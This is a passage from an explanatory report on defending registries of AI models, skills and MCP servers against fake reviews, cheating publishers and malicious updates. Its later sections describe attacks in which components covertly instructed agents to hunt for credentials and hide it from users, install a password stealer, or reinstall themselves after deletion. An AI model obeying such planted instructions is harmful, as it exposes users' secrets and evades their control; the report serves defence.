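Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo publish components and use one another's. Ana gives three-quarters of her trust to Ben and a quarter to Cleo. Ben gives all of his to Ana, and Cleo divides hers equally between Ana and Ben. The operator pre-trusts only Ana and sets *a* to 0.2. The scores settle when

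- Ana = 0.8 × (Ben + 0.5 × Cleo) + 0.2
- Ben = 0.8 × (0.75 × Ana + 0.5 × Cleo)
- Cleo = 0.8 × 0.25 × Ana

The solution is about 0.53 for Ana, 0.36 for Ben and 0.11 for Cleo.

Cleo then opens seven fake accounts. She gives them all her trust, and they give all of theirs to her. The table shows what happens, and compares it with a version that pre-trusts every account equally, including the fakes:

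| Account | Ana pre-trusted, before | Ana pre-trusted, after | All equal, before | All equal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.532 | 0.385 | 0.447 | 0.069 |
| Ben | 0.362 | 0.231 | 0.397 | 0.062 |
| Cleo | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.156 | 0.405 |
| Seven fakes together | – | 0.171 | – | 0.464 |

When all accounts are pre-trusted equally, Cleo rises from last place to first because every fake account brings a share of the pre-trust. Pre-trusting Ana prevents that. Cleo's score still doubles, because the reputation she receives from Ana circulates among her own accounts instead of flowing back to Ana and Ben, but a thousand fake accounts would help her no more than one. If Ana stopped trusting her, the scores of Cleo and all her fake accounts would fall to zero.

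In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust reduced the number of fake downloads even when 70% of the accounts were working together to cheat. This result depends on the pre-trusted accounts being honest, so the researchers suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers. The method also loses useful information by counting negative results as zero, so a reviewer who has had bad experiences with an account gives it the same score as one they have never dealt with.

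### What it takes to resist fake accounts

Treating all accounts equally is a problem for other reputation systems besides EigenTrust. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can withstand Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on which account is which.

An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole network. Suppose Cleo creates a fake Ana, a fake Ben and a fake Cleo, who trust one another exactly as the originals do. Nothing in the pattern distinguishes the two groups, so the fake Ana must get the same score as the real one. Ranking by the number of likes has the same weakness, because it counts every account's like equally.

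A Sybil-proof system therefore has to measure reputation relative to particular accounts. A registry could use staff accounts, or it could give each builder a personal ranking that starts from their colleagues' accounts. Cleo's doubled score shows that a trusted starting point is not enough. Cheng and Friedman also set out conditions under which scores based on paths or flows of trust from a starting account are Sybil-proof.

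In a flow-based system, each account limits how much trust it extends to another, as a pipe limits the flow of water. *AgentValve* (2026) uses such limits to control payments between AI agents. An attacker can create any number of accounts and set generous limits among them without increasing the trust that honest accounts extend to the group. If Ana's limit for Cleo is three votes and nobody else trusts Cleo, then Cleo and a hundred fake accounts can cast only three votes in total. The registry must count the group's votes together, because if it calculated each account's limit separately, every fake account could cast three votes.

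*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead limits the damage each malicious user can do to honest users. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. That would suit a registry where one group of builders likes a component that another finds useless.

All these methods put newcomers at a disadvantage. A good publisher has no reputation until trusted users try its components, and without a reputation, they may never try them. A registry can reserve a few prominent places for new components that have passed its other checks. An attacker could also steal a trusted account or spend months earning real trust, and the next release might then be harmful even though the reputation is genuine.

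### Public feedback in ERC-8004

ERC-8004, in use since 29 January 2026, is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the number, so an agent's good reviews may be weak evidence about the person now running it.

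The reputation registry stores a numerical rating, up to two labels for what it measures, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it. Reviewers can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the main networks in mid-May.

The original *ERC-8004* proposal (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client's feedback when it accepted a task. This would have stopped strangers from leaving feedback, but an owner could still have authorised fake clients. Ethereum's later draft of *ERC-8004* lets anyone except an agent's owner or operators rate the agent, even without having used it. The draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and leaves it to others to build systems for judging reviewers.

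The version in use divides the work in the same way. A program that requests an agent's average rating must specify which reviewers to count. This could let each buyer start from people they trust, as Cheng and Friedman's result requires, but buyers need to know which reviewers are trustworthy. The systems meant to identify them had not appeared by the time of the first large study.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. (This is a different team from Xiong and Zhang, who studied ClawHub.) They counted about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. They then looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, a sign that one person may control them.

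| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | Typical cost of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds does not prove fraud, since an exchange or sign-up service may fund many unrelated people. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and labels on each, which looks automated. The purpose is less clear. Bought praise could explain why the flagged ratings raised the typical score on Ethereum by 11 points, but not why they lowered it on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1 points. Both figures cover only agents that also had ratings from other reviewers.

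The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Reviewers also use different scales. Under the label "review", some give up to 5 points and others up to 100. Ratings labelled "revenues" average about 1,640, so an average across labels is meaningless.

The averages are also easy to manipulate, because the registry accepts values up to 10<sup>38</sup>. An attacker can move the average of an agent with *n* ratings from *m* to a target *τ* by posting a single rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

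Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent such extreme values but not ordinary inflation. To raise an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* to a score of *τ*, an attacker would then need about *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) perfect ratings. Raising an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 80 to 90 would take 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 perfect ratings. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings, so a single perfect rating, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, is enough to push the median agent past 90.

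So far, little money is at stake. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, and the mean was $16.74. They did not try to measure whether false ratings had cost anyone money. The ratings are unreliable, but the harm will depend on whether people start using them for larger purchases.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each label, medians instead of averages, and a cap on the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. A median resists extreme values, but a group that posts most of an agent's ratings can still control it. The cap addresses this, but an attacker can avoid it by funding each account separately.

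They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because a seller can open a second account and pay itself, losing only the transaction fees. A stronger deterrent has to make a seller who posts a false rating risk something it can't return to itself.

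## Requiring deposits and penalising bad work

A registry can require publishers to post a deposit, or stake. A publisher who commits misconduct loses some or all of it, a penalty known as slashing. The operator has to decide how large the stake should be, what counts as misconduct and who rules on it.

Hugging Face, ClawHub and the official MCP Registry take no deposits from publishers, and no open registry of models or skills appears to have tried them. The evidence on deposits comes from economic theory and from blockchain networks, some of which pay people to run AI models and check one another's work.

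### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a publisher can gain *G* by cheating, the registry catches cheats with probability *p*, and a cheat who is caught loses a stake of *S*. Cheating then earns *G* − *pS* on average, so it is profitable only if *S* is less than *G*/*p*. If the registry wrongly convicts honest publishers at a rate of *f*, each honest publisher loses *fS* on average.

The scanner error rates that Xiong and Zhang measured on ClawHub can serve as an illustration, with *G* set at $10,000:

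| Scanner | Cheats caught (*p*) | Honest publishers convicted (*f*) | Stake needed | Expected loss of an honest publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 18.72% | $16,400 | $3,070 |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | $46,100 | $2,130 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | $39,800 | $6,160 |

No registry should confiscate a deposit based on such a flag, since these rates also cover problems that aren't malicious. But honest publishers should care about their expected loss, which is *G* × *f*/*p* at the smallest deposit that deters. In the table, this loss is lowest for static analysis, even though it misses most problems and requires the largest deposit. The difficulty for publishers is raising the $46,100 deposit.

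A deposit above *G*/*p* deters someone who joins only to cheat. A publisher who has already paid the deposit compares cheating with honest work, which also carries an expected loss of *fS*, so deterring that publisher requires *S* to exceed *G*/(*p* − *f*), or about $23,600 with the language-model scanner. If *f* is nearly as high as *p*, no affordable deposit works, because honest publishers lose theirs almost as often as cheats do.

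Appeals help a great deal. If they overturn 90% of wrongful convictions and 5% of correct ones, the first stake in the table rises only to about $17,200, while the honest publisher's expected loss falls to about $320. But the registry has to pay people to hear the appeals, and it could face thousands of them.

The registry also has to hold deposits long enough. A hidden trigger in a model may go unnoticed for months, and *p* includes only the cheats caught before they withdraw their deposit. If the registry finds half of the remaining cheats every three months, returning deposits after three months instead of six lowers the share caught from 75% to 50%, and the deposit must be 50% larger to compensate.

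A ban adds to the deterrent if the publisher expected to earn profits later. If the ban would cost the publisher *V* in future profits, the stake has to exceed only *G*/*p* − *V*, so a *V* of $6,000 would lower the minimum stake from $16,400 to $10,400. This works only if the publisher can't recover those profits under a new name.

The gain from cheating usually grows with downloads. A thief who makes $2 from each installation would make the $10,000 in the example from a skill with 5,000 installations, but $100,000 from one with 50,000, which would require a stake of about $164,000. A deposit set at publication will therefore be too small for the most widely used skills. The registry could require a larger deposit as a component spreads, or limit how many people can install it until the publisher adds to the stake. A single deposit per account can also be too small, because the owner can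 misuse every skill in the account at once.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller who, in each period, either earns a fee on the business it handles or steals part of that business, losing its stake and starting again with almost no reputation. Sellers with better reputations handle more business, so a good reputation gives a seller more to lose but also more to steal.

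Suppose reputation changes slowly and there is no stake. The temptation to steal then grows with reputation if

*θ* > *h* / (1 − *β*),

where *θ* is the share of the business the seller can steal, *h* is the fee and *β* is the value today of a dollar earned next period. The right-hand side is what a steady dollar of business per period is worth in fees, now and in the future. With a fee of 6% and a *β* of 0.95, it comes to 1.2, so a seller who could steal 70% becomes less tempted as their reputation grows. With a *β* of 0.9 it comes to 0.6, and the same seller becomes more tempted. These values are illustrations, not estimates from a real market.

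A stake reduces what the seller gains by stealing, but it also ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. If locking up a dollar for one period costs more than 1 − *β*, a larger stake can increase a very successful seller's temptation to steal. In the simplest version of the model, this never makes an honest seller steal as long as the cost of the stake stays below the fee. Gatta and colleagues leave open whether it can when the cost is higher.

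They also show that stealing is more attractive when the seller keeps part of their reputation afterwards. A registry that confiscates a publisher's deposit should therefore remove the publisher's ratings as well.

### Faults that a machine can prove

Deposits work best when *p* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0, which is possible for faults that a program can prove. If a publisher signs two statements giving different hashes for the same version of a model, anyone can prove the fault by checking both signatures, without guessing at the publisher's intentions. A file with the wrong hash is just as easy to detect, but the registry must confirm that it came from the publisher, not an intruder.

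Ethereum's validators post a stake to help run the blockchain. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that slashing, which takes stake from validators and removes them from the network, applies only when they break very specific rules. The penalty is light for an isolated case and severe when many validators offend within a short time. Other validators can earn a reward by reporting the evidence. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* lists penalties of 0.01% to 100% of the stake on that blockchain, and people who back a validator with their own tokens lose money too.

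Heavier penalties for simultaneous offences would suit a skill registry, because attackers often upload the same malware from several accounts. Rewards for evidence of an offence are useful too, but they must be well below the deposit. Otherwise, a cheat could report their own offence from a second account and get most of the deposit back.

Some developers want to use deposits to settle disputes about whole computations. A post on Ethereum's discussion forum describes AgentChain, a system in which a worker locks up collateral and returns a result that anyone may dispute. The two sides compare their records of the computation at several points, find the first stretch where they differ, and divide that stretch again until one step remains. If they divide it into eight parts each time, 11 rounds can reduce 4 billion steps to one, because 8<sup>11</sup> is about 8.6 billion. A program checks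 that step, and the loser's collateral goes to the winner. The method requires honest machines to produce identical results, and hosted language models often don't.

Many harmful components break no rule that a program could check. The ClawHub skill that steered users towards affiliate links was an unaltered file from its real publisher, so somebody had to decide whether it was misleading.

### Who judges everything else

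| Judge | How the decision comes about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Staff examine the evidence | The company may have an interest in the outcome |
| Staked validators | People with a deposit score the work and earn more if their scores match the others' | They may copy one another |
| A token vote | Holders vote in proportion to their tokens | A few rich holders can decide, and the rest have little reason to study the case |
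| A jury | Jurors drawn at random from people with a stake | Jurors may vote for the answer they expect to win |

The best-known trial of token voting was in token-curated registries, an idea that attracted much interest around 2017. An applicant posts a deposit to join a list, and anyone can challenge the entry by matching the deposit. Token holders then vote, and the winning party and the voters in the majority share the loser's deposit.

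Suppose each deposit is $100 and the loser's deposit is split equally between the winner and the voters in the majority. A challenger gains $50 by winning and loses $100 by losing, so a challenge makes sense only with more than a two-thirds chance of success. A voter with 1% of the majority's tokens earns 50 cents, which is poor pay for reading a skill and all its scripts. Larger deposits would pay voters better but keep more publishers out.

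Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, uses juries, and people who stake more of its token are more likely to be selected. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money at the expense of those who don't. Anyone who appeals has to pay for a larger jury. Supporters argue that jurors who can't coordinate will each vote for the truth because they expect the others to do the same. This is plausible when the truth is easy to see. But when a skill is designed to look harmless, a juror who finds the hidden problem may expect the others to miss it, and would lose money by voting against the majority.

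Paying voters for agreeing with the majority also makes votes cheap to buy. Suppose voters earn $10 for being in the majority and nothing otherwise. A dishonest publisher promises $11 to anyone who votes "safe", payable only if "unsafe" wins. If "safe" wins, a "safe" vote earns $10 and an "unsafe" vote earns nothing. If "unsafe" wins, a "safe" vote earns $11 and an "unsafe" vote earns $10. Everyone does better by voting "safe", so "safe" wins and the publisher pays nothing. The bribe works only if voters trust the promise and can prove how they voted, so a secret ballot that leaves them without proof makes bribery much harder.

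### Scoring by stake on Bittensor

Bittensor is the largest working example of staked validators in AI. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work with up to 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Its token, TAO, had a total market value of $3.4 billion. "Miners" do the work, such as answering prompts, and validators score it. Each subnet pays 41% of its newly created tokens to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

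Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out how scores turn into payments:

1. Each validator gives every miner it has evaluated a score, called a weight.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and it reduces any higher scores to that level.
3. It adds up the remaining scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake. Miners share their part of the reward in proportion to the totals.
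4. Validators earn more if they have more stake and if they gave high scores to miners who end up well paid. By default, the part of a score that the network cut off earns them nothing, as Bittensor's *bonds_penalty* explains.

Suppose three validators score two miners, X and Y, and one of the validators, Faye, is secretly working with Y. The table leaves out the averaging of validators' rewards over time.

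| Validator | Stake | Scores for X and Y | After the reduction | Share of the validators' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 40% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 45.9% |
| Emil | 35% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 44.6% |
| Faye | 25% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.3 | 9.6% |

Y receives 33.1% of the miners' reward, compared with 43.5% if Faye's score had counted in full. Faye's own share is far below her share of the stake, so favouring Y costs her a lot.

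The protection disappears if Faye has 51% of the stake. The highest score for X that half of the stake supports is then zero, so X earns nothing and Y gets all of the miners' reward. On its website, Bittensor therefore promises resistance to manipulation only when honest participants hold the majority of the stake.

The website also describes "slashing" the voting stake of colluding validators, but the formula reduces their rewards and doesn't take their deposited tokens. When the network removes the worst-performing subnet to make room for another, it converts the stakers' tokens back to TAO and returns them rather than confiscating them, according to *What happens to my stake when a subnet deregisters?* A dishonest validator on Bittensor therefore risks losing future income and seeing the token's price fall, which is a weaker threat than losing *S*.

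### Copying instead of checking

Emil earned the most per unit of stake in the example because his scores matched the final level for both miners. A validator can get the same result without testing any miners, by working out the typical score from what other validators have published. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that validators who copied this way earned more than honest ones.

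Bittensor encrypts the scores and publishes them only after a delay, so copiers have to use old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested a similar scheme on past data from 30 subnets, with a simulated copier who held 5% of the stake in each. With a long enough delay, the copier earned less than the median validator in 20 subnets, but in the other ten, delays of up to 23 hours were not enough.

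Validators normally kept 18% of the rewards on stake that other people entrusted to them, so a copier who handed its stake to an honest validator would have kept only 82%. Giving up copying would have made sense if the copier's return had fallen to 82% of the median, but it never fell that low. In most of the 20 subnets, extending the delay beyond six hours made little further difference. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners.

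No delay helps if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores stay accurate. TrustedStake, a company that manages staked TAO, claims that copiers and honest validators now earn almost the same, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. Even if that is true, copiers still profit more because they don't pay for testing.

Opentensor discusses two alternatives. One is to mix in tasks with known answers and penalise validators who get them wrong. The penalty follows the same formula as a stake, so if 2% of tasks are tests and skipping a task saves $1, the penalty must be at least $50. The other, called peer prediction, suits work with no known answer. In one version, two validators earn money for agreeing about the same miner and lose money for agreeing about different miners. Two validators who give every miner top marks agree in both cases, so they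 earn nothing. Opentensor did not test either idea in its simulation.

### Who holds the stake and what it rewards

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together reach the 51% of stake needed for control. Those figures include miners, who don't need a large stake to earn rewards, but among validators alone the top 1% still held about two-thirds of the stake.

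Rewards followed stake more closely than performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80–0.95, as expected, since the formula pays them by stake. For miners, it was 0.50–0.80, while the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10–0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth rather than quality. That may go too far for miners, because their pay formula doesn't include their own stake. Successful miners may simply have saved more tokens. The study also measured performance by the network's own trust score, which reflects agreement among validators and is a weak indicator of answer quality.

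The data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so concentration may be different now. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. They propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which they calculate would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A rich holder could get around this cap by splitting their stake among several wallets.

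A small group that can change a network's software can also change how votes count, so control of the rules matters as much as control of the scores. Covenant AI, which ran one of the most prominent subnets, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to regain control over its work. That is one side's account of the dispute. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that three people manage the keys for network upgrades.

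Inference.net openly keeps control of penalties on its test network. Operators of AI models post a stake, and the company's governance manages the keys for suspending operators and slashing their stakes, according to its *Network Security* page. At least a day must pass between suspension and slashing, and the operator can't withdraw the stake in the meantime. Unlike on Polkadot, people who lend tokens to an operator risk nothing, so they have less reason to choose a careful one. The money from penalties goes to accounts that the protocol controls, so the company may have an interest in penalising operators.

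A "stake" may carry no penalty. The Safe Foundation, which runs a validation network for blockchain transactions, says nobody can lose staked tokens through slashing during the current test phase. Before treating a stake as a guarantee, builders should find out what it covers and who, if anyone, has lost one.

### Paying for a second opinion under ERC-8004

ERC-8004's validation registry takes a looser approach. In Ethereum's text of the standard, an agent's owner names a validator and links to a job's inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100, which it can revise later. The validator might repeat the work with a stake at risk, check a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware. The standard leaves payment and slashing to the validator's own network, so a score doesn't mean anyone has staked money on it.

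The registry had no confirmed launch on the main networks by mid-May, so its weaknesses are mostly predictions. The most obvious is that an agent's owner chooses its validators. QuickNode, a blockchain services company, warns about validators who score every agent between 95 and 100, and about "safety" scores with no published test behind them. Buyers can see all the requests made for an agent, including failed ones, but the owner can register the agent again and start with a clean record. *ERC-8294*, an extension proposed in 2026, would have a network select the validators and combine their answers, but the owner would still choose the network.

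### Whom deposits exclude

Supporters of staking argue that it lets strangers do business without identity documents or dependence on a company. Losing a deposit also hurts a cheat who could easily replace a banned account, while honest publishers lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5% a year, a publisher with a stake of $16,400 would forgo $820 annually.

Critics reply that many good publishers don't have $16,400, while a criminal group may regard it as a business expense. The barrier for judges can be even higher. Bittensor requires validators to have a stake weight of 1,000 and a place among a subnet's top 64 validators, according to its 2025 *Validators btcli guide*. Each TAO adds 0.18 to that weight, so someone staking only TAO would need about 5,600, worth $1.9 million at the March 2026 price. Validators can also use the subnet's own token, which counts in full,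 or attract stake from other people, but both routes favour those who already have money or a following.

For free models and skills, compulsory deposits would probably drive away more students and hobbyists than attackers. They make more sense for publishers who sell something. For example, the provider of a hosted model could promise to forfeit a set sum if a sample of the model's answers fails an agreed test. A registry could also offer faster review to publishers who choose to post a deposit, and let a university or an open-source foundation post it for those who can't afford to. The registry should take the money automatically only for faults that a program can prove. For other faults, it should wait until a person has confirmed the fault and the publisher has had a chance to appeal.

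## Controlling updates and removing bad components

A publisher who has passed every check, and even posted a deposit, can change a component afterwards, as the account behind two of the malicious GGUF models did by replacing their chat templates. Builders therefore have to decide which updates to accept and when, and the registry has to decide what to do when a component it approved turns out to be harmful.

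### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm that let an agent send email through Postmark. The publisher had copied the code from Postmark's GitHub repository. Postmark had not yet published a server on npm and had nothing to do with this one.

Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's address. Recipients can't see blind copies, and the agent received only a confirmation that the message had been sent.

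When Koi asked for an explanation, the publisher of postmark-mcp deleted the package without replying. This ended new downloads, but installed copies kept running until their users removed them, as Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) warned. The Hacker News (2025) puts the total at 1,643 downloads, including the harmless versions. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess that assumes a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation.

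The publisher in this case released all the harmless versions within about two days, and the malicious ones were available for about eight. Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18, the last, to 17 September. This fits a ReversingLabs page from 29 September, which lists version 1.0.9 as 14 days old. The Hacker News dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, and the package was gone by the 25th. Koi's account, which describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months", does not match these dates. Fifteen working versions may look like a long record, so a registry should show a package's age beside its version number.

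### A server that changed after three calls

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server called productivity-suite that became malicious without an update. It had one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counted each user's tool calls and, after the third, began sending the agent different tool descriptions and prompts, with instructions to look for login keys and cloud passwords and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong, although the server's public source code contained the trigger.

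On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) to other people's AI projects. Most would have connected those projects to this server. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, published the findings two days later. By then, maintainers had closed 19 of the requests and merged none, so the campaign may have had no victims.

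### Skills that were harmless for six days

The July 2026 campaign that reached 1.7 million installations used copies of real skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account that copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name. The copied skills were still identical to the harmless originals when they appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July.

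On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They sent the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a short trial on a machine that already had Paperclip could have missed the attack.

Six days was enough for the attack to succeed, though The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes its success to patience. The leading skill was eighth on the trending list on the day the attacker added the guide. The figure of 1.7 million is the sum of the installation counters for the whole family as of 1 August. One person could account for several installations, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

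### Changes outside the component

A component can become malicious even if its own files never change. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from January 2026 in which a script used an outside package without specifying its version. When reviewers checked the component, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. Its author could later publish a malicious version, which the script would fetch on its next run.

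*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a similar experiment from June. A security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it, then replaced the text at one of the skill's links. A reviewer of such a skill has to consider what it will fetch later as well as what it contains now. The safest policy is to reject skills that take instructions from a web page the publisher can edit, unless the builder can store a fixed copy of the text.

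### Which controls would have worked

The table compares six controls on the three real attacks:

| Control | postmark-mcp | Deadbugz | Paperclip skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning an exact version | Yes, for users who already had a harmless version | No | Yes, for users with skill files from before 11 July |
| Waiting seven days before each update | Perhaps a day too short | No | No |
| Asking for approval when a description changes | No | Yes | Only if the check covers every file |
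| Rescanning | Yes, if the scanner compares versions | Only if it makes more than three calls or reads the source | Probably, if it reads or follows the setup guide |
| Public log of versions | No, but it helps to trace users | No | No, but it dates the change |
| Remote disabling | Only after discovery | Only after discovery | Only after discovery |

To pin a component, a builder records the hash of the version they tested and refuses any other. On npm, publishers can't change a released version or reuse its number, even after deleting it. For a skill stored on GitHub, the builder can pin the commit. A lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses, also pins outside packages, such as those in the January demonstration.

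Pinning does not protect people whose first version is malicious. Most of the Paperclip installations probably came after 11 July, so pinning would have kept the harmful guide in place. Pinning also fails with a remote server, because the builder has no program to hash. Even a local copy of the Deadbugz server would have contained the hostile text from the start.

Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find problems. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that in eight of the ten software package attacks examined by software engineer William Woodruff, the window was less than a week. Security firms scan new releases as they appear, so nobody else has to become a victim first. But a seven-day wait would have let version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp through on 24 September, possibly a day before the package disappeared. The Paperclip skills would have required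 a wait of more than three weeks. Zenity (2026) reports that a malicious skill gained 250,000 installations over several months before anyone noticed, so no practical waiting period would have been long enough.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had tried its option to wait before proposing a new release in the first ten months. Of the general delays still in use at the end, 64.3% were seven days. Builders can also set a minimum release age in npm itself, which Willison notes added the option in February 2026.

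Checking for changed descriptions is the best defence against Deadbugz. The agent's program has to compare descriptions throughout a session, because a check at startup would come before the third call. It should also compare the server's prompts. Users who receive frequent approval requests may approve them without reading, so the program should highlight the words that changed. These checks would not have exposed postmark-mcp, whose publisher changed the code but not the description.

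Rescanning is easier when the scanner can compare a release with the previous one. Koi's scanner flagged postmark-mcp because the new version behaved differently. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Skill catalogues could do the same, since a delay that short should bother few publishers.

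A public log shows which users were exposed to an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. Zenity Labs used GitHub's history to establish the day the Paperclip skills became harmful. The log is less useful for a remote server, which can send each user different text without releasing a new version.

Remote disabling is the only one of these controls that can stop copies already on people's machines. The agent's program could check a signed list of banned hashes and addresses before starting a component. Disabling a component can't recover passwords it has already stolen, and whoever controls the list could break thousands of working systems by mistake or shut out a competitor. The list's operator should publish every ban with a reason, and users should be able to override a ban after reading a warning.

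A builder can combine several of these controls with little effort by pinning all versions, waiting a week before installing ordinary updates, and requiring approval for changed descriptions.

### When the update is a security fix

Pinning a version or waiting to update holds back good updates as well as bad ones. For example, a builder who pinned an old version of Hugging Face's `diffusers` library would have kept the flaws that let malicious repositories run code.

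Suppose a component has 20 releases a year and one release in 2,000 is malicious. A builder who installs each one immediately has about a 1% chance per year of installing a malicious release. If waiting seven days avoids eight in ten of these, as in Woodruff's sample, the risk falls to 0.2%. But if four of the releases fix security flaws, the builder also spends 28 more days a year with flaws that attackers can read about. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through each flaw during its extra week is below 0.2%, which is the 0.8-point reduction in risk divided among the four flaws. These rates are invented, but one rule shouldn't apply to every update, because the chance of an attack could easily exceed that limit when a serious flaw is in a program that strangers can reach over the internet.

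In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated 12 months of updates for npm projects and found that pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. It could also increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 packages, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample. Exposure could rise because the projects pinned only the packages they used directly. Those packages could still bring in new versions of others, and npm may install several versions of a package when requirements conflict.

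The result is a warning against partial pinning and doesn't apply in the same way to a lock file, which fixes the whole set of dependencies. But a lock file protects only the finished application, and a package's author can't pass one on to people who build on the package. He and colleagues calculate that if 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, the average spread of malicious updates across npm would fall by nearly 30%. If packages could pass on their whole pinned set, the reduction could reach 75%.

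For an urgent fix, the builder can skip the wait and pin the repaired version. An attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix, so before updating, the builder should read the changes and look for a description of the flaw from someone other than the publisher.

### How to remove a component

Once a registry learns that a component is harmful, deleting it immediately can destroy evidence and leave users unaware of the danger. A better procedure has six steps:

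1. **Report.** The registry accepts reports from anyone and asks for the version, the file's hash and the harmful behaviour. It gives the reporter a contact and a deadline for a decision.
2. **Freeze.** Staff stop downloads and updates, suspend the account's other releases and keep a private copy of the files. They also reserve the name. npm normally publishes a placeholder when it deletes a package, but it once failed to do so for packages it had removed as spam, and other users published new versions under 11 of the names.
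3. **Notify installers.** The registry contacts the users it can identify and publishes a warning that programs can read. The public database OSV did this for postmark-mcp on 26 September 2025. Its record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, so software can compare it with what a user has installed.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The registry cancels the publisher's access tokens. Users replace every password or key the component could have read, but only after removing the component, which might otherwise steal the new ones. With postmark-mcp, this included any passwords sent by email.
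5. **Search for copies.** Staff look for the same files under other names and accounts, and users check the instructions their agent reads at startup. Zenity found one skill that directed the agent to install it again if anyone deleted it.
6. **Publish the findings.** The registry gives the affected versions, dates and hashes, says what it doesn't know, and corrects the record if a publisher wins an appeal.

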